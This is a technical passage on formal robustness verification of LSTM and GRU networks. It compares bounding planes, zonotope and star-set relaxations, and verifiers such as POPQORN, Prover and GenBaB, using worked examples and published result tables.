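With the rules so far, bounding the product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ takes three relaxations, one for each curve and one for the multiplication. A verifier can also treat the product as a single function of two variables. Over the rectangle of values that $x$ and $y$ can take, its graph is a curved surface, and the verifier looks for one plane below the surface and one above it:

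$$A_l x + B_l y + C_l \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; A_u x + B_u y + C_u.$$

At each step, an LSTM hidden unit multiplies the input gate by the candidate and the output gate by $\tanh(c_t)$, and both products have this form. It also multiplies the forget gate by the previous cell state, a product of the form $\sigma(x)\,y$. Three pairs of planes can therefore replace eight separate relaxations, five for the curves and three for the products.

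### What a single pair of planes gains

In the earlier example, the gate has $x \in [-2, 2]$ and the candidate has $y \in [-1, 1]$. At $y = 1$ the product rises from 0.091 to 0.671 as the gate opens. The narrowest pair of parallel planes that bounds the product is $0.381y \pm 0.290$, which just covers this range at $y = 1$. Tilting the planes in the $x$ direction does not help, because the surface rises with $x$ where $y$ is positive and falls where $y$ is negative. The table compares this pair with the chained relaxations at two points and over the whole rectangle.

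| Relaxation | At $(0, 0)$, true value 0 | At $(2, 1)$, true value 0.671 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chord bands, then the simple product rule | ±0.397 | $[-0.016, 0.777]$ | ±0.777 |
| Endpoint-slope bands, then the simple product rule | ±0.461 | $[-0.251, 0.671]$ | ±0.671 |
| Star with flat and steep lines, then McCormick | ±0.334 | 0.671 | ±0.671 |
| One pair of parallel planes | ±0.290 | $[0.091, 0.671]$ | ±0.671 |

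The single pair of bounds lies within the bounds from both zonotope chains at every point of the rectangle. It has the linear term of the chord method and the exact range of the endpoint slopes, so there is no need to choose between them here. The chains are looser because they bound each factor's error separately, and the product rule then allows all the errors to take their worst values at once.

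In the middle of the rectangle, the star is looser than the single pair of planes, but it is exact at the corner, where several of its inequalities meet. Neither set contains the other. A star could also store the two planes as extra inequalities and keep the advantages of both.

All four relaxations assume that $x$ and $y$ can take any pair of values in the rectangle. In an LSTM, both depend on the same frame and the same previous hidden state, so parts of the rectangle may be unreachable. Requiring the planes to bound the product in those parts too makes them looser than necessary.

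### Why the best planes have no formula

The usual aim is to minimise the volume between the plane and the surface. The volume under a plane over a rectangle is the rectangle's area times the plane's height at the centre. The best lower plane is therefore the one that is highest at the centre without rising above the surface anywhere.

The plain product $xy$ is easy to bound with planes. The difference between $xy$ and a plane is always smallest at a corner, so checking the four corners is enough, and the McCormick inequalities give the planes directly. The surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ is neither convex nor concave, and a bounding plane can touch it at a corner, along an edge or in the interior. Ryou and colleagues describe the search for the lower plane as a problem in six unknowns: three coefficients, the two coordinates of a contact point and a multiplier for the constraint. They say that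 the best bounds for sigmoid and tanh on their own have closed forms, but some of those bounds are tangents that have to be found numerically.

### Three ways to find planes

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) uses gradient descent to search for tilted planes that fit better than the flat planes at the surface's maximum and minimum, which are always valid. It then works backwards from the class scores as DeepPoly-style bounds do, replacing hidden entries and then cell states with their planes until only the frames remain.

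POPQORN takes a lot of computation for two reasons. It needs the ranges of all pre-activations and cell states before it can fit planes, and it finds each range by treating that quantity as an output and running the procedure again. It also uses binary search to look for the largest $\varepsilon$ it can certify, and every new $\varepsilon$ changes the ranges and therefore the planes.

*Cert-RNN*, which Du, Ji and colleagues presented in 2021, requires the two planes to be parallel. The product then has the form

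$$z = ax + by + c + \delta\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{new}} \in [-1, 1],$$

and since $x$ and $y$ are already combinations of earlier weights, so is $z$. The result stays a zonotope and gains one generator per product, where the chain of relaxations adds three for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. Parallel planes cannot leave a smaller volume than planes with independent slopes. In the example above they leave the same volume, because no upper plane can be appreciably lower at the centre than 0.290.

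According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), *Cert-RNN* improves on POPQORN by keeping the correlation between variables and handling the nonlinear operations faster. However, POPQORN also expresses each score in terms of the frames, so it loses correlations only at the end, when it bounds the correct class's score and each rival's score separately. A zonotope verifier can bound the difference between the two scores instead.

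Prover, the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, finds each plane in three steps.

1. It draws random points $(x_i, y_i)$ from the rectangle, 100 of them in the experiments.
2. It solves a linear program for the plane that lies below the surface at all these points and has the smallest total gap there. The only variables are the three coefficients, so this is quick.
3. It computes the smallest value of surface minus plane over the whole rectangle and adds this number, which is negative if the plane rises above the surface somewhere, to the constant $C_l$.

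The third step makes the plane sound. Although the best plane has no closed form, the worst violation by a *given* plane does. Writing $s = \sigma(x)$ and $t = \tanh(y)$, and dropping the index from the coefficients, the difference has a stationary point where

$$s(1 - s)\,t = A, \qquad s(1 - t^2) = B.$$

Eliminating $t$ gives a polynomial of degree four in $s$:

$$s^4 - (2 + B)s^3 + (1 + 2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0.$$

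Prover evaluates the difference at the corners of the rectangle, at the roots inside it, and at the stationary points on its four edges, which it finds by solving quadratics. The smallest value is the exact shift. For $\sigma(x)\,y$, Prover can ignore the interior because every stationary point there is a saddle. Upper planes work the same way. As the number of samples grows, the plane approaches the best one with high probability. Ryou and colleagues say POPQORN's gradient descent lacks this guarantee.

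### Choosing planes for the margin

The plane with the smallest gap is the best description of one product, but the certificate depends on the margin. Ryou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single LSTM cell that reads one number $x \in [-1.2, 1.2]$. The cell has two hidden entries. In the first, all four pre-activations equal $x$, and in the second they all equal $u = 0.5x + 1$. With zero initial states the forget gate has no effect, so with subscripts numbering the entries,

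$$\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= \sigma(x)\tanh(x), & h_1 &= \sigma(x)\tanh(c_1),\\
c_2 &= \sigma(u)\tanh(u), & h_2 &= \sigma(u)\tanh(c_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The input is robust if $h_2 - h_1$ is always positive. With only one input, this is easy to check directly, and the smallest margin is about 0.10, at $x = 1.2$. We want to know whether the planes are enough to prove robustness.

After collecting terms, Prover's published planes with the smallest gaps give

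$$\begin{aligned}
h_2 &\ge 0.04u + 0.46c_2 + 0.01, & c_2 &\ge 0.34u + 0.09,\\
h_1 &\le -0.09x + 0.66c_1 + 0.14, & c_1 &\le 0.34x + 0.25.
\end{aligned}$$

Substituting the bounds on $c_1$ and $c_2$, and then $u = 0.5x + 1$, gives

$$h_2 \ge 0.098x + 0.248, \qquad h_1 \le 0.134x + 0.305, \qquad h_2 - h_1 \ge -0.036x - 0.057.$$

The last expression is lowest at $x = 1.2$, where it is about −0.10. Ryou and colleagues give −0.11; the difference is probably due to rounding in the printed coefficients, and the verdict is "unknown" with either value.

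Prover then computes more planes for each product by cutting the rectangle along each diagonal in turn, which gives four overlapping triangles, and repeating the sampling in each triangle. Each new plane uses samples from only one triangle, but the shift still makes it valid over the whole rectangle. With the original plane, this gives five candidates for each lower bound and five for each upper bound. Any weighted average of the five candidates for a bound is also valid if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

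For the lower bound on $h_2$, three of the five candidates are the original plane and the other two are $0.13u + 0.63c_2 - 0.17$. Prover treats the lower bound on the margin as a function of all the weights in the network and increases it by gradient ascent. In this example it gives the second plane a total weight of 0.69, so that

$$h_2 \ge 0.10u + 0.58c_2 - 0.11.$$

With similar changes to the other bounds, the margin is at least 0.01, which certifies the input. Evaluating both planes at the two ends of the input range shows why the new one works better:

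| | True $h_2$ | Smallest-gap plane | Combined plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = -1.2$ | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.062 |
| $x = 1.2$ | 0.537 | 0.427 | 0.495 |

The combined plane is much looser at $x = -1.2$, but the true margin there is 0.18, which is large enough that the proof still holds. At $x = 1.2$, where the margin is smallest, the combined plane is closer to the true value by 0.07. A rule based on one product alone cannot account for where the margin is tight, so minimizing the gap at each neuron does not necessarily give the best certificate. Ryou and colleagues note that earlier work on ReLU networks had found the same.

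The example's printed range for $c_2$, $[-0.79, 0.62]$, is wrong, since the true value is never negative and reaches 0.77 at $x = 1.2$. Both lower planes for $h_2$ are sound on a range of about $[0.23, 0.79]$, so the error is probably only in the text.

The refinement adds work because Prover repeats it for every rival class, with up to 100 rounds of gradient steps each. Prover stops as soon as the bound becomes positive, so easy inputs finish early. A star that stored all five candidates as inequalities would not need the gradient steps, since the linear program would find the best combination. However, the star would have many more constraints.

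### Certified radii, certified shares and run times

Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They cut each image into slices, which the network reads as frames, and allowed every pixel in every frame to change by up to $\varepsilon$. (Zhang and colleagues, who developed RNN-Guard, describe POPQORN as a defence against changes to a single frame, which does not fit this experiment.) For five LSTMs, the table gives the average certified radius, the largest $\varepsilon$ that POPQORN can certify, and the average size of the smallest successful attack that Ko and colleagues found.

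| Frames | Hidden units | Certified radius | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.0218 | 0.2893 | 13 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.0218 | 0.3303 | 15 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The smallest harmful perturbation lies somewhere between the two values. The certified radius halves from 4 frames to 14, but the attack needs a larger perturbation at 14 frames. This suggests that the bounds become looser on longer sequences, not that the networks become more fragile, unless the attack also gets weaker with length. For comparison, Ko and colleagues computed an estimate without a guarantee, which puts the radius for 14 frames at 0.122, about twelve times the certified value.

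Computing the certified radii took about four hours for 1,000 sequences of 4 frames, and a day for sequences of 14 frames, on a server with 16 graphics processors. Ko and colleagues also computed radii for single frames. In a question-classification task, the three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. *Cert-RNN* likewise uses its bounds to find the most sensitive word in a sentence.

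Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on an MNIST network with 7 frames and 32 hidden units, perturbing one frame at a time. Prover certified larger radii at every frame, with both single and combined planes. The first frame is the hardest because its perturbation passes through every later step. For that frame, the average time per image was 65 seconds with single planes, 348 with combined planes and 2,160 with POPQORN. Prover's developers ran this comparison themselves, on only ten images. Their time for POPQORN may also be too high, since Ko and colleagues' own times amount to about 1,400 processor-seconds per 14-frame sequence on older hardware, though they processed many sequences in parallel.

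Ryou and colleagues then fixed $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, let all frames change, and counted how many of the first 100 correctly classified images Prover could certify:

| Frames | Hidden units | LSTM layers | Single planes | Combined planes | Seconds per image, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73 | 92 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92 | 93 | 27.0 |
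| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 | 32.1 |

On networks with one layer and 4 frames, combining planes barely helps, because single planes already certify almost everything. The difference grows with the number of layers and with $\varepsilon$. On the two-layer network at $\varepsilon = 0.013$, single planes certified 39 percent of images and combined planes 89 percent. Ryou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks give the optimizer more weights to adjust. Longer sequences reduce certification more than extra layers do. The combined method loses 28 of its 91 certificates when the sequence grows from 4 frames to 7.

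Certified radii and shares of images certified are hard to compare across papers. Ko and colleagues' LSTM with 7 frames and 32 units has an average certified radius of 0.0165, yet Prover certifies only 63 percent of images at 0.01 on a network of the same size. Each team trained its own network, and Ko and colleagues may have considered only one rival class per image.

Prover's main application is speech. The first classifier recognises spoken digits with 83.6 percent accuracy, using two LSTM layers of 32 units each and about 15 frames per recording. With single planes, Prover certified 86 percent of recordings at −90 dB and 70 percent at −80 dB. Replacing the planes in the audio preprocessing with plain intervals reduced these shares to 61 and 20 percent. At −70 dB, the combined planes certified twice as many recordings as the single ones.

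The second speech classifier distinguishes 35 words with two layers of 50 units. The combined planes certified 75 percent of recordings at −110 dB and 46 percent at −100 dB. In 16-bit audio the peak of a signal is at most 32,768 steps, so a perturbation at −100 dB is at most a third of a step, which is too small for the format to store.

The largest network has four LSTM layers of 256 units each and recognises six activities, such as walking, from motion-sensor readings. The verifier again certified more inputs with combined planes than with single ones at every perturbation size. Verification was faster than for speech despite the larger network, because the verifier had only five rival classes to rule out.

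### Splitting ranges inside the network

If the combined planes are still too loose, the verifier can split the range of a quantity inside the network, as Lin and Hong's example did with a pre-activation, and bound each part separately. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method that keeps splitting these ranges until it has proved every part or runs out of time.

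For the earlier gate product, splitting the gate's range $[-2, 2]$ at 0 reduces the half-width of the best parallel planes from 0.290 to 0.157 on the upper half and 0.146 on the lower. Prover uses its triangles only to find more candidate planes, each of which has to hold over the whole rectangle, whereas a plane in GenBaB has to hold only on its own part of the rectangle.

A ReLU has an obvious splitting point, but a smooth curve does not, and the midpoint of the range is often a poor choice. GenBaB therefore tries many splitting points in advance and picks the one that leaves the smallest total gap between the upper and lower bounds on the two parts. It stores the results in a lookup table for ranges between −5 and 5. When a quantity enters several operations, GenBaB adds up the gaps for all of them. In an LSTM, for instance, the cell state $c_t$ enters both $\tanh(c_t)$ and the product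 with the next forget gate. Building the table for an LSTM took 761 seconds, but it can be reused for every input to that network.

GenBaB also has to decide which quantity to split, and computing the full margin bound for every option would take too long. During the first pass, it stores linear bounds on each internal quantity in terms of the input. To estimate the effect of a split, it updates only the operations that read the split quantity, then uses the stored bounds to relate the result directly to the input.

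GenBaB builds on α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the international competition in 2023 and 2024. On LSTMs it relaxes sigmoid, tanh and multiplication separately instead of fitting planes to the whole gate product. Its planes for a multiplication are adjustable. For factors $x \in [l_x, u_x]$ and $y \in [l_y, u_y]$, the lower plane is

$$xy \;\ge\; \alpha\,(l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y) + (1 - \alpha)\,(u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

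The two expressions in brackets are the lower McCormick planes. They have the same height at the centre of the rectangle, so they tie under the smallest-gap rule. The verifier instead adjusts $\alpha$ to improve the final bound, much as Prover adjusts its weights.

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on three LSTMs, allowing up to 300 seconds of splitting per image. The first network is one of Prover's, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The other two classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with $\varepsilon = 1/255$. The table shows how many images each method certified. It also shows the number of images on which an attack failed, which is the most a sound verifier could certify.

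| Network | Attack failed | Prover | Adjustable planes | Adjustable planes and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 98 | 63 | 82 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 100 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 100 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 100 difficult images, not the full test set. Shi and colleagues selected these after removing the images that a simpler version of their own method could certify and those that an attack could break. They ran Prover themselves, but their count of 63 for the MNIST network matches the one Prover's developers published. They chose this network because Prover already certified more than 90 percent of images on the others in its main experiments. They did not compare with *Cert-RNN*, whose code they had not obtained, although *Cert-RNN* announced that it would be released.

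On the MNIST network, bounding each operation separately with adjustable planes certified 19 more images than bounding whole products with Prover's planes. A single pair of planes can bound one product more tightly, as the first table shows, but how the verifier optimizes the relaxation for the margin seems to matter more.

Splitting adds only two images on that network and four or five on the others, but in the same experiments it raised the count from 4 to 60 on a feed-forward network with sine activations and from 1 to 49 on a small vision transformer. One likely reason for the difference is that GenBaB, to save time, does not recompute the ranges of other quantities after a split. In an LSTM, a split at an early step tightens the operations that use the split quantity, but the ranges at all later steps stay as wide as before.

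*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) focuses on the bounding planes and attributes low verification rates to methods that bound nonlinear parts individually. A truncated rectangular prism is the solid that two planes enclose over a rectangle. Shi and colleagues' splitting does not depend on a particular relaxation, so a verifier could combine it with tighter planes.

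## One step of an LSTM and one step of a GRU

The rules for affine maps, activation functions and products cover every operation in a gated layer. A verifier handles one time step by applying them in the order the network computes its new state. The looseness of the result depends both on the individual rules and on whether quantities used several times in the step keep their shared weights from one operation to the next.

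### The LSTM update, line by line

The table shows one step for one hidden unit. "New weights" means new generators in a zonotope or new predicate variables in a star. The star bounds each activation with three or four lines and each product with the McCormick inequalities.

| Line | Exact or relaxed | New weights | New star constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pre-activations | exact | 0 | 0 |
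| $i_t$, $f_t$, $o_t$ (sigmoid) and $g_t$ (tanh) | relaxed | 4 | 12–16 |
| $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot g_t$ | relaxed | 2 | 8 |
| Their sum, $c_t$ | exact | 0 | 0 |
| $\tanh(c_t)$ | relaxed | 1 | 3–4 |
| $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | relaxed | 1 | 4 |
| Total per hidden unit | | 8 | 27–32 |

The new frame adds one weight per perturbed feature, regardless of the number of hidden units. With one pair of planes per gate product, the totals fall to 3 new weights and 6 star constraints. The first step needs fewer weights and constraints because $c_0$ is zero, so the forget gate has no effect.

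A star verifier that uses linear programs needs five new ranges per unit, for the four pre-activations and for $c_t$. The ranges of the gates follow from those of their pre-activations. Each range takes two programs, so a layer of 32 units needs 320 programs at every step.

The two exact lines stay exact only if $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ use the same weights, since both depend on the same earlier frames. The verifier should therefore store them as one set with two entries per hidden unit. Tran and colleagues describe the same benefit in NNV's analysis of control systems, where the state of the controlled machine and the controller's commands share one set of predicate variables. This sharing removed the runaway over-approximation of their earlier polyhedron method.

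Glunt, Siefert and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks*, break the step down further, until every nonlinear operation has a single input. They replace each product with two squares:

$$i\,g = \tfrac14 (i + g)^2 - \tfrac14 (i - g)^2.$$

Their program does this automatically. For an LSTM with one input and 5 hidden units, whose gates use the piecewise-linear hard sigmoid, it produces more than 100 intermediate quantities. The hybrid zonotope for one step has 8,841 continuous weights, 4,295 binary weights and 4,615 equations, although only 681 combinations of the binary weights are possible. A star built as in the table would describe a step of this size with 35 new weights and at most 140 constraints. However, the star is a single convex set, so it cannot match the bends in the network's response.

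The example is also easier than a typical step because Glunt and colleagues start from known hidden and cell states. The product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ therefore multiplies an uncertain gate by a constant and needs no relaxation. At the next step, the cell state would be uncertain, and this product would need two squares as well.

### A one-unit LSTM by hand

Take a single unit with old cell state 1. Its forget gate has pre-activation $x$, its input gate $-x$ and its candidate $x$, where $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. The new cell state is

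$$c_t = \sigma(x) \cdot 1 + \sigma(-x)\tanh(x).$$

The cell state $c_t$ rises with $x$, from −0.288 at $x = -1$ to 0.936 at $x = 1$. Interval arithmetic bounds both gates by $[0.269, 0.731]$ and the candidate by $[-0.762, 0.762]$. The input term $i_t g_t$ then lies in $[-0.557, 0.557]$, and adding the forget term $f_t c_{t-1}$ gives $c_t \in [-0.288, 1.288]$.

The lower bound is exact because the values it uses for the two gates and the candidate all occur at $x = -1$. The upper bound combines the forget gate and the candidate at $x = 1$ with the input gate at $x = -1$. It uses 0.731 for both gates, although they must add up to 1 because $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$. Restoring this link between the forget gate and the input term is enough to make the upper bound exact. With $i_t = 1 - f_t$, the new state is $f_t + (1 - f_t)g_t$, which is at most $0.731 + 0.269 \cdot 0.762 = 0.936$ even if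 $g_t$ varies independently. Restoring only the link between the input gate and the candidate works almost as well, because $\sigma(-x)\tanh(x)$ never exceeds 0.207 and the bound becomes 0.938.

A zonotope keeps such links through the weight $\epsilon_1 = x$. With chord bands for the activations and the simple product rule, it gives

$$c_t = 0.5 + 0.612\,\epsilon_1 + 0.007\,\epsilon_2 + 0.041\,\epsilon_3 + 0.201\,\epsilon_4.$$

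The weights $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ cover the errors of the forget gate and the candidate, and $\epsilon_4$ covers the quadratic part of the product. This zonotope ranges over $[-0.361, 1.361]$, which is wider than the interval result. The shared weight helps only when a later operation cancels it, so the last column of the table shows the range after a layer subtracts $0.6x$ from the cell state.

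| Method | $c_t$ | $c_t - 0.6x$ |
|---|---|---|
| True range | $[-0.288, 0.936]$ | $[0.312, 0.519]$ |
| Intervals | $[-0.288, 1.288]$ | $[-0.888, 1.888]$ |
| Zonotope, endpoint slopes, simple product rule | $[-0.288, 1.288]$ | $[-0.075, 1.075]$ |
| Zonotope, chords, simple product rule | $[-0.361, 1.361]$ | $[0.239, 0.761]$ |
| Zonotope, chords, product rule that treats squares separately | $[-0.361, 1.185]$ | $[0.239, 0.585]$ |
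| Star with linear programs | $[-0.288, 0.936]$ | $[0.258, 0.725]$ |

Athavale and colleagues define an operation that fixes some of a zonotope's weights and moves their contribution into the centre. This shows how much of the zonotope's width comes from the input itself. For any fixed $x$, the chord zonotope with the simple product rule bounds $c_t$ within an interval of width 0.50, while interval arithmetic still gives the full width of 1.58.

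The better product rule uses the fact that the input gate falls as the candidate rises. Their product contains $-\epsilon_1^2$, which is never positive, so the rule lowers the upper bound by 0.176. Combining this zonotope with the interval result would give $[-0.288, 1.185]$.

The star gives the exact range of $c_t$. Its lines for sigmoid and tanh meet at both ends of the input range, and the McCormick inequalities are exact at the corners, so the star has no slack at $x = -1$ or $x = 1$, where $c_t$ takes its extreme values. But the verifier has to solve linear programs to get this range. The quick estimate uses only the separate bounds on $f_t$ and on the product, so it gives the same range as the interval result.

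A verifier that bounds $\sigma(u)\tanh(v)$ in one piece must choose among many planes. Over the square $[-1, 1]^2$, every plane

$$A u + (0.381 - A)\,v + 0.176$$

with $A$ between 0.08 and 0.14 lies above the surface. All these planes have the same height at the centre, so they tie under the smallest-gap rule. Substituting $u = -x$ and $v = x$ gives an upper bound of $1.288 - 2A$ on the cell state, which varies from 1.13 to 1.01 depending on the plane. Prover's search for the best combination of planes could exploit this difference.

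Pal and Johnson build the LSTM step from four star operations: the affine map, the Minkowski sum, the activation and the elementwise product. Their printed product rule uses separate predicate variables for the two factors, and the Minkowski sum also treats its two terms as independent. In this example, a verifier that followed both rules could not improve on the interval result, even with perfect rules for sigmoid and tanh.

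An upper bound of 1.288 on $c_t$ instead of 0.936 raises the upper bound on $\tanh(c_t)$ only from 0.733 to 0.859, so less of the excess reaches the hidden state. The cell state passes to the next step without going through tanh, so it carries the whole excess of 0.352.

### The GRU's update gate

From here on, $n_t$ stands for the GRU's candidate and the update gate $z_t$ weights the old state, as in the networks that Zhang and colleagues verify:

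$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}.$$

The following table gives the costs of one step per hidden unit.

| Line | Exact or relaxed | New weights | New star constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations of both gates | exact | 0 | 0 |
| $r_t$ and $z_t$ (sigmoid) | relaxed | 2 | 6–8 |
| Product with the reset gate | relaxed | 1 | 4 |
| Pre-activation of the candidate | exact | 0 | 0 |
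| $n_t$ (tanh) | relaxed | 1 | 3–4 |
| $(1 - z_t) \odot n_t$ and $z_t \odot h_{t-1}$ | relaxed | 2 | 8 |
| Their sum, $h_t$ | exact | 0 | 0 |
| Total per hidden unit | | 6 | 21–24 |

Suppose the candidate and the old state are both 1, as in the earlier GRU example, but $z$ ranges over $[0.2, 0.8]$. The new state is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic returns $[0.4, 1.6]$ because it treats $z$ and $1 - z$ as independent.

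Shared weights remove this error if the verifier relaxes the sigmoid once and computes $1 - z$ from the result. Glunt and colleagues warn that if a program relaxes the same quantity twice, the two approximations are uncoupled and can take different values for the same input. Their algorithm therefore checks each new intermediate quantity against all earlier ones. Relaxing $z$ and $1 - z$ separately with chord bands would give $1 \pm 0.034$, an avoidable error, though much smaller than with intervals.

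One can also rewrite the update so that the gate appears only once:

$$h_t = n_t + z_t \odot (h_{t-1} - n_t).$$

When both states are 1, the difference is 0 and even interval arithmetic returns exactly 1. The rewriting also replaces two products with one, reducing the totals to 5 weights and 17–20 constraints. But $n_t$ now appears twice, which may cause the same problem again. To test this, let $n_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ range independently over $[0.4, 0.6]$, with $z$ in $[0.2, 0.8]$ as before. The new state is a weighted average of the two, so its true range is $[0.4, 0.6]$.

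| Method | $(1 - z)n + zh$ | $n + z(h - n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $[0.16, 0.96]$ | $[0.24, 0.76]$ |
| Zonotope, simple product rule | $[0.34, 0.66]$ | $[0.34, 0.66]$ |
| Star, McCormick inequalities | $[0.40, 0.60]$ | $[0.34, 0.66]$ |

With intervals, the rewriting tightens the bounds here but not in general. If both states range over $[-0.6, 0.6]$, the original form gives $[-0.96, 0.96]$ and the rewritten one gives $[-1.56, 1.56]$. The rewriting helps when the gate is uncertain and the states are nearly known.

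Interval bounds also depend on which state is written outside the product. The one-unit LSTM above is in effect a GRU update, because its two gates add up to 1. The old state is $h = 1$, the candidate is $n = \tanh(x)$ and the gate is $z = \sigma(x)$. With intervals, $n + z(h - n)$ gives $[-0.70, 2.05]$, which is worse than before. The equivalent form $h + (1 - z)(n - h)$ gives the exact range $[-0.288, 0.936]$, because the state that appears twice is now $h$, whose value is known.

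For zonotopes with the simple product rule, the rewriting never loosens the result. Both forms have the same linear part. If $r_z$, $r_n$ and $r_h$ are the half-widths of the gate, the candidate and the old state, the original form adds an error of $r_z(r_n + r_h)$. The rewritten form adds $r_z$ times the half-width of $h - n$. That half-width is at most $r_n + r_h$, and it is smaller when the two states share weights that cancel.

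For the range of a star, the original form is better. Let $u_n$ and $u_h$ be the upper bounds of the candidate and the old state. The McCormick inequalities imply

$$(1 - z)\,n \le (1 - z)\,u_n, \qquad z h \le z\,u_h,$$

so the new state cannot exceed the larger of the two bounds. The lower bounds work the same way. The rewritten form has only one product, between the gate and a difference that can have either sign, and this relation disappears.

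A star can also have the right range but be too loose at particular input values. If $n_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ are the same uncertain quantity $0.5 + 0.1\epsilon$, the rewritten update gives exactly that quantity. The original form still has the right range, but at $\epsilon = 0$ and $z = 0.5$ it allows values up to 0.56, although the true value is 0.5. A star can store both forms, which requires one more weight and four more constraints.

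### The reset gate

The GRU's other difficulty comes earlier in the step. In an LSTM, every product comes after the activations of its factors, and its result goes into a sum or leaves the cell. The reset gate's product goes into a tanh. Zhang and colleagues use the version with the gate after the matrix:

$$n_t = \tanh\big(W_n x_t + b_n + r_t \odot (U_n h_{t-1} + b'_n)\big).$$

The verifier must relax the product first and then relax tanh over the resulting range, so an error in the first relaxation makes the second one worse. For example, if the pre-activation is $2rh$, with $r$ in $[0.2, 0.8]$ and $h$ in $[0.5, 1]$, its true range is $[0.2, 1.6]$, but the simple zonotope rule gives $[-0.1, 1.6]$. On this wider interval, the chord band for tanh has a half-width of 0.112 instead of 0.079. The candidate then carries both errors into the product with $1 - z_t$.

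A McCormick star computes the exact range for this product, so its lines for tanh are as tight as the star's rule permits. The star still allows the pre-activation to vary by 0.15 in either direction when $r$ and $h$ are in the middle of their ranges, and the lines for tanh add more slack.

The position of the reset gate affects the error too. Let $\rho_j$ be the half-width of reset gate $j$ and $\eta_j$ that of hidden entry $j$. If the gate comes before the matrix, the simple product rule adds an error of

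$$\sum_j |U_{kj}|\,\rho_j\,\eta_j$$

to the pre-activation of candidate $k$. If it comes after the matrix, the error is $\rho_k$ times the half-width of entry $k$ of $U_n h_{t-1}$. That half-width is at most $\sum_j |U_{kj}|\,\eta_j$, and it is smaller if hidden entries share weights that cancel. When all the gates are equally uncertain, the second version therefore never has the larger error. The two versions are different networks, however, so a verifier cannot switch from one to the other after training.

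Ryou and colleagues say that their method extends easily to GRUs, but they test it only on LSTMs. Their two kinds of planes can bound all the products in a GRU step. The planes for $\sigma(x)\,y$ cover the reset product and $z_t \odot h_{t-1}$, and the planes for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ cover $(1 - z_t) \odot n_t$, since $1 - \sigma(a) = \sigma(-a)$. However, bounding the two update-gate products separately relaxes the same gate twice, and the reset product still needs its own relaxation inside the tanh.

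### Clipping to known ranges

Some properties of a cell hold for every input, and a verifier can use them to cut impossible values from a computed set. A GRU state that starts in $[-1, 1]$ stays there, because the candidate is a tanh output and each new entry is a weighted average of the candidate and the old entry:

$$|h_t| \le (1 - z_t)\,|n_t| + z_t\,|h_{t-1}| \le 1.$$

The initial state is usually zero, so for a layer with $n$ units, the verifier can intersect the set of hidden states with the box $[-1, 1]^n$ at every step. In the update-gate example, this shrinks the interval result from $[0.4, 1.6]$ to $[0.4, 1]$.

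Clipping a star adds two linear constraints per unit and no new weights. If the star uses the original form of the update and its bounds on $n_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ lie within $[-1, 1]$, the McCormick inequalities already imply both constraints. The clip still helps with quick range estimates, which do not use those inequalities. A zonotope cannot store the constraints, so the verifier has to keep the box alongside it, as RNN-Guard does.

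On Yelp reviews, RNN-Guard's box raised the share of certified reviews from 15.67 to 27.37 percent for an LSTM with 32 units, but only from 21.69 to 22.07 percent for a GRU of the same size. Zhang and colleagues derive their boxes from the ranges of activations and gate products, and they do not mention clipping the GRU's new state to $[-1, 1]$ in their rules. Without clipping, boxes for the two products in the update-gate example would add up to $[0.4, 1.6]$, which may be one reason the GRU gained so little.

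An LSTM's hidden state also stays within $[-1, 1]$, since it is a gate times a tanh, but its cell state can leave that range, even though Glunt and colleagues give $[-1, 1]$ as its range. For example, if the forget gate, input gate and candidate all equal 0.9 at every step, a cell state that starts at 0 reaches 0.81 after one step and $0.9 \cdot 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.539$ after two. Clipping the cell state to $[-1, 1]$ would therefore be unsound, because it could remove states that the network reaches and produce false certificates.

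The input term can add at most 1 in absolute value, so the sound bound for one step is

$$|c_t| \le \bar f\,|c_{t-1}| + 1,$$

where $\bar f$ is the upper bound on the forget gate. In the one-unit example this allows values up to 1.731, so it removes nothing from the interval result.

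## Star-set verification of LSTM and GRU networks in practice

Two star-based tools can analyse gated networks. NNV, a MATLAB toolbox, gained support for LSTM layers in 2023, when Pal and Johnson used it to verify audio classifiers. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a newer Python tool that handles both LSTM and GRU layers with a variant of the star set called the sparse star. The NNV results need more caution, because the product rule that Pal and Johnson print is unsound and several of their figures are inconsistent with each other.

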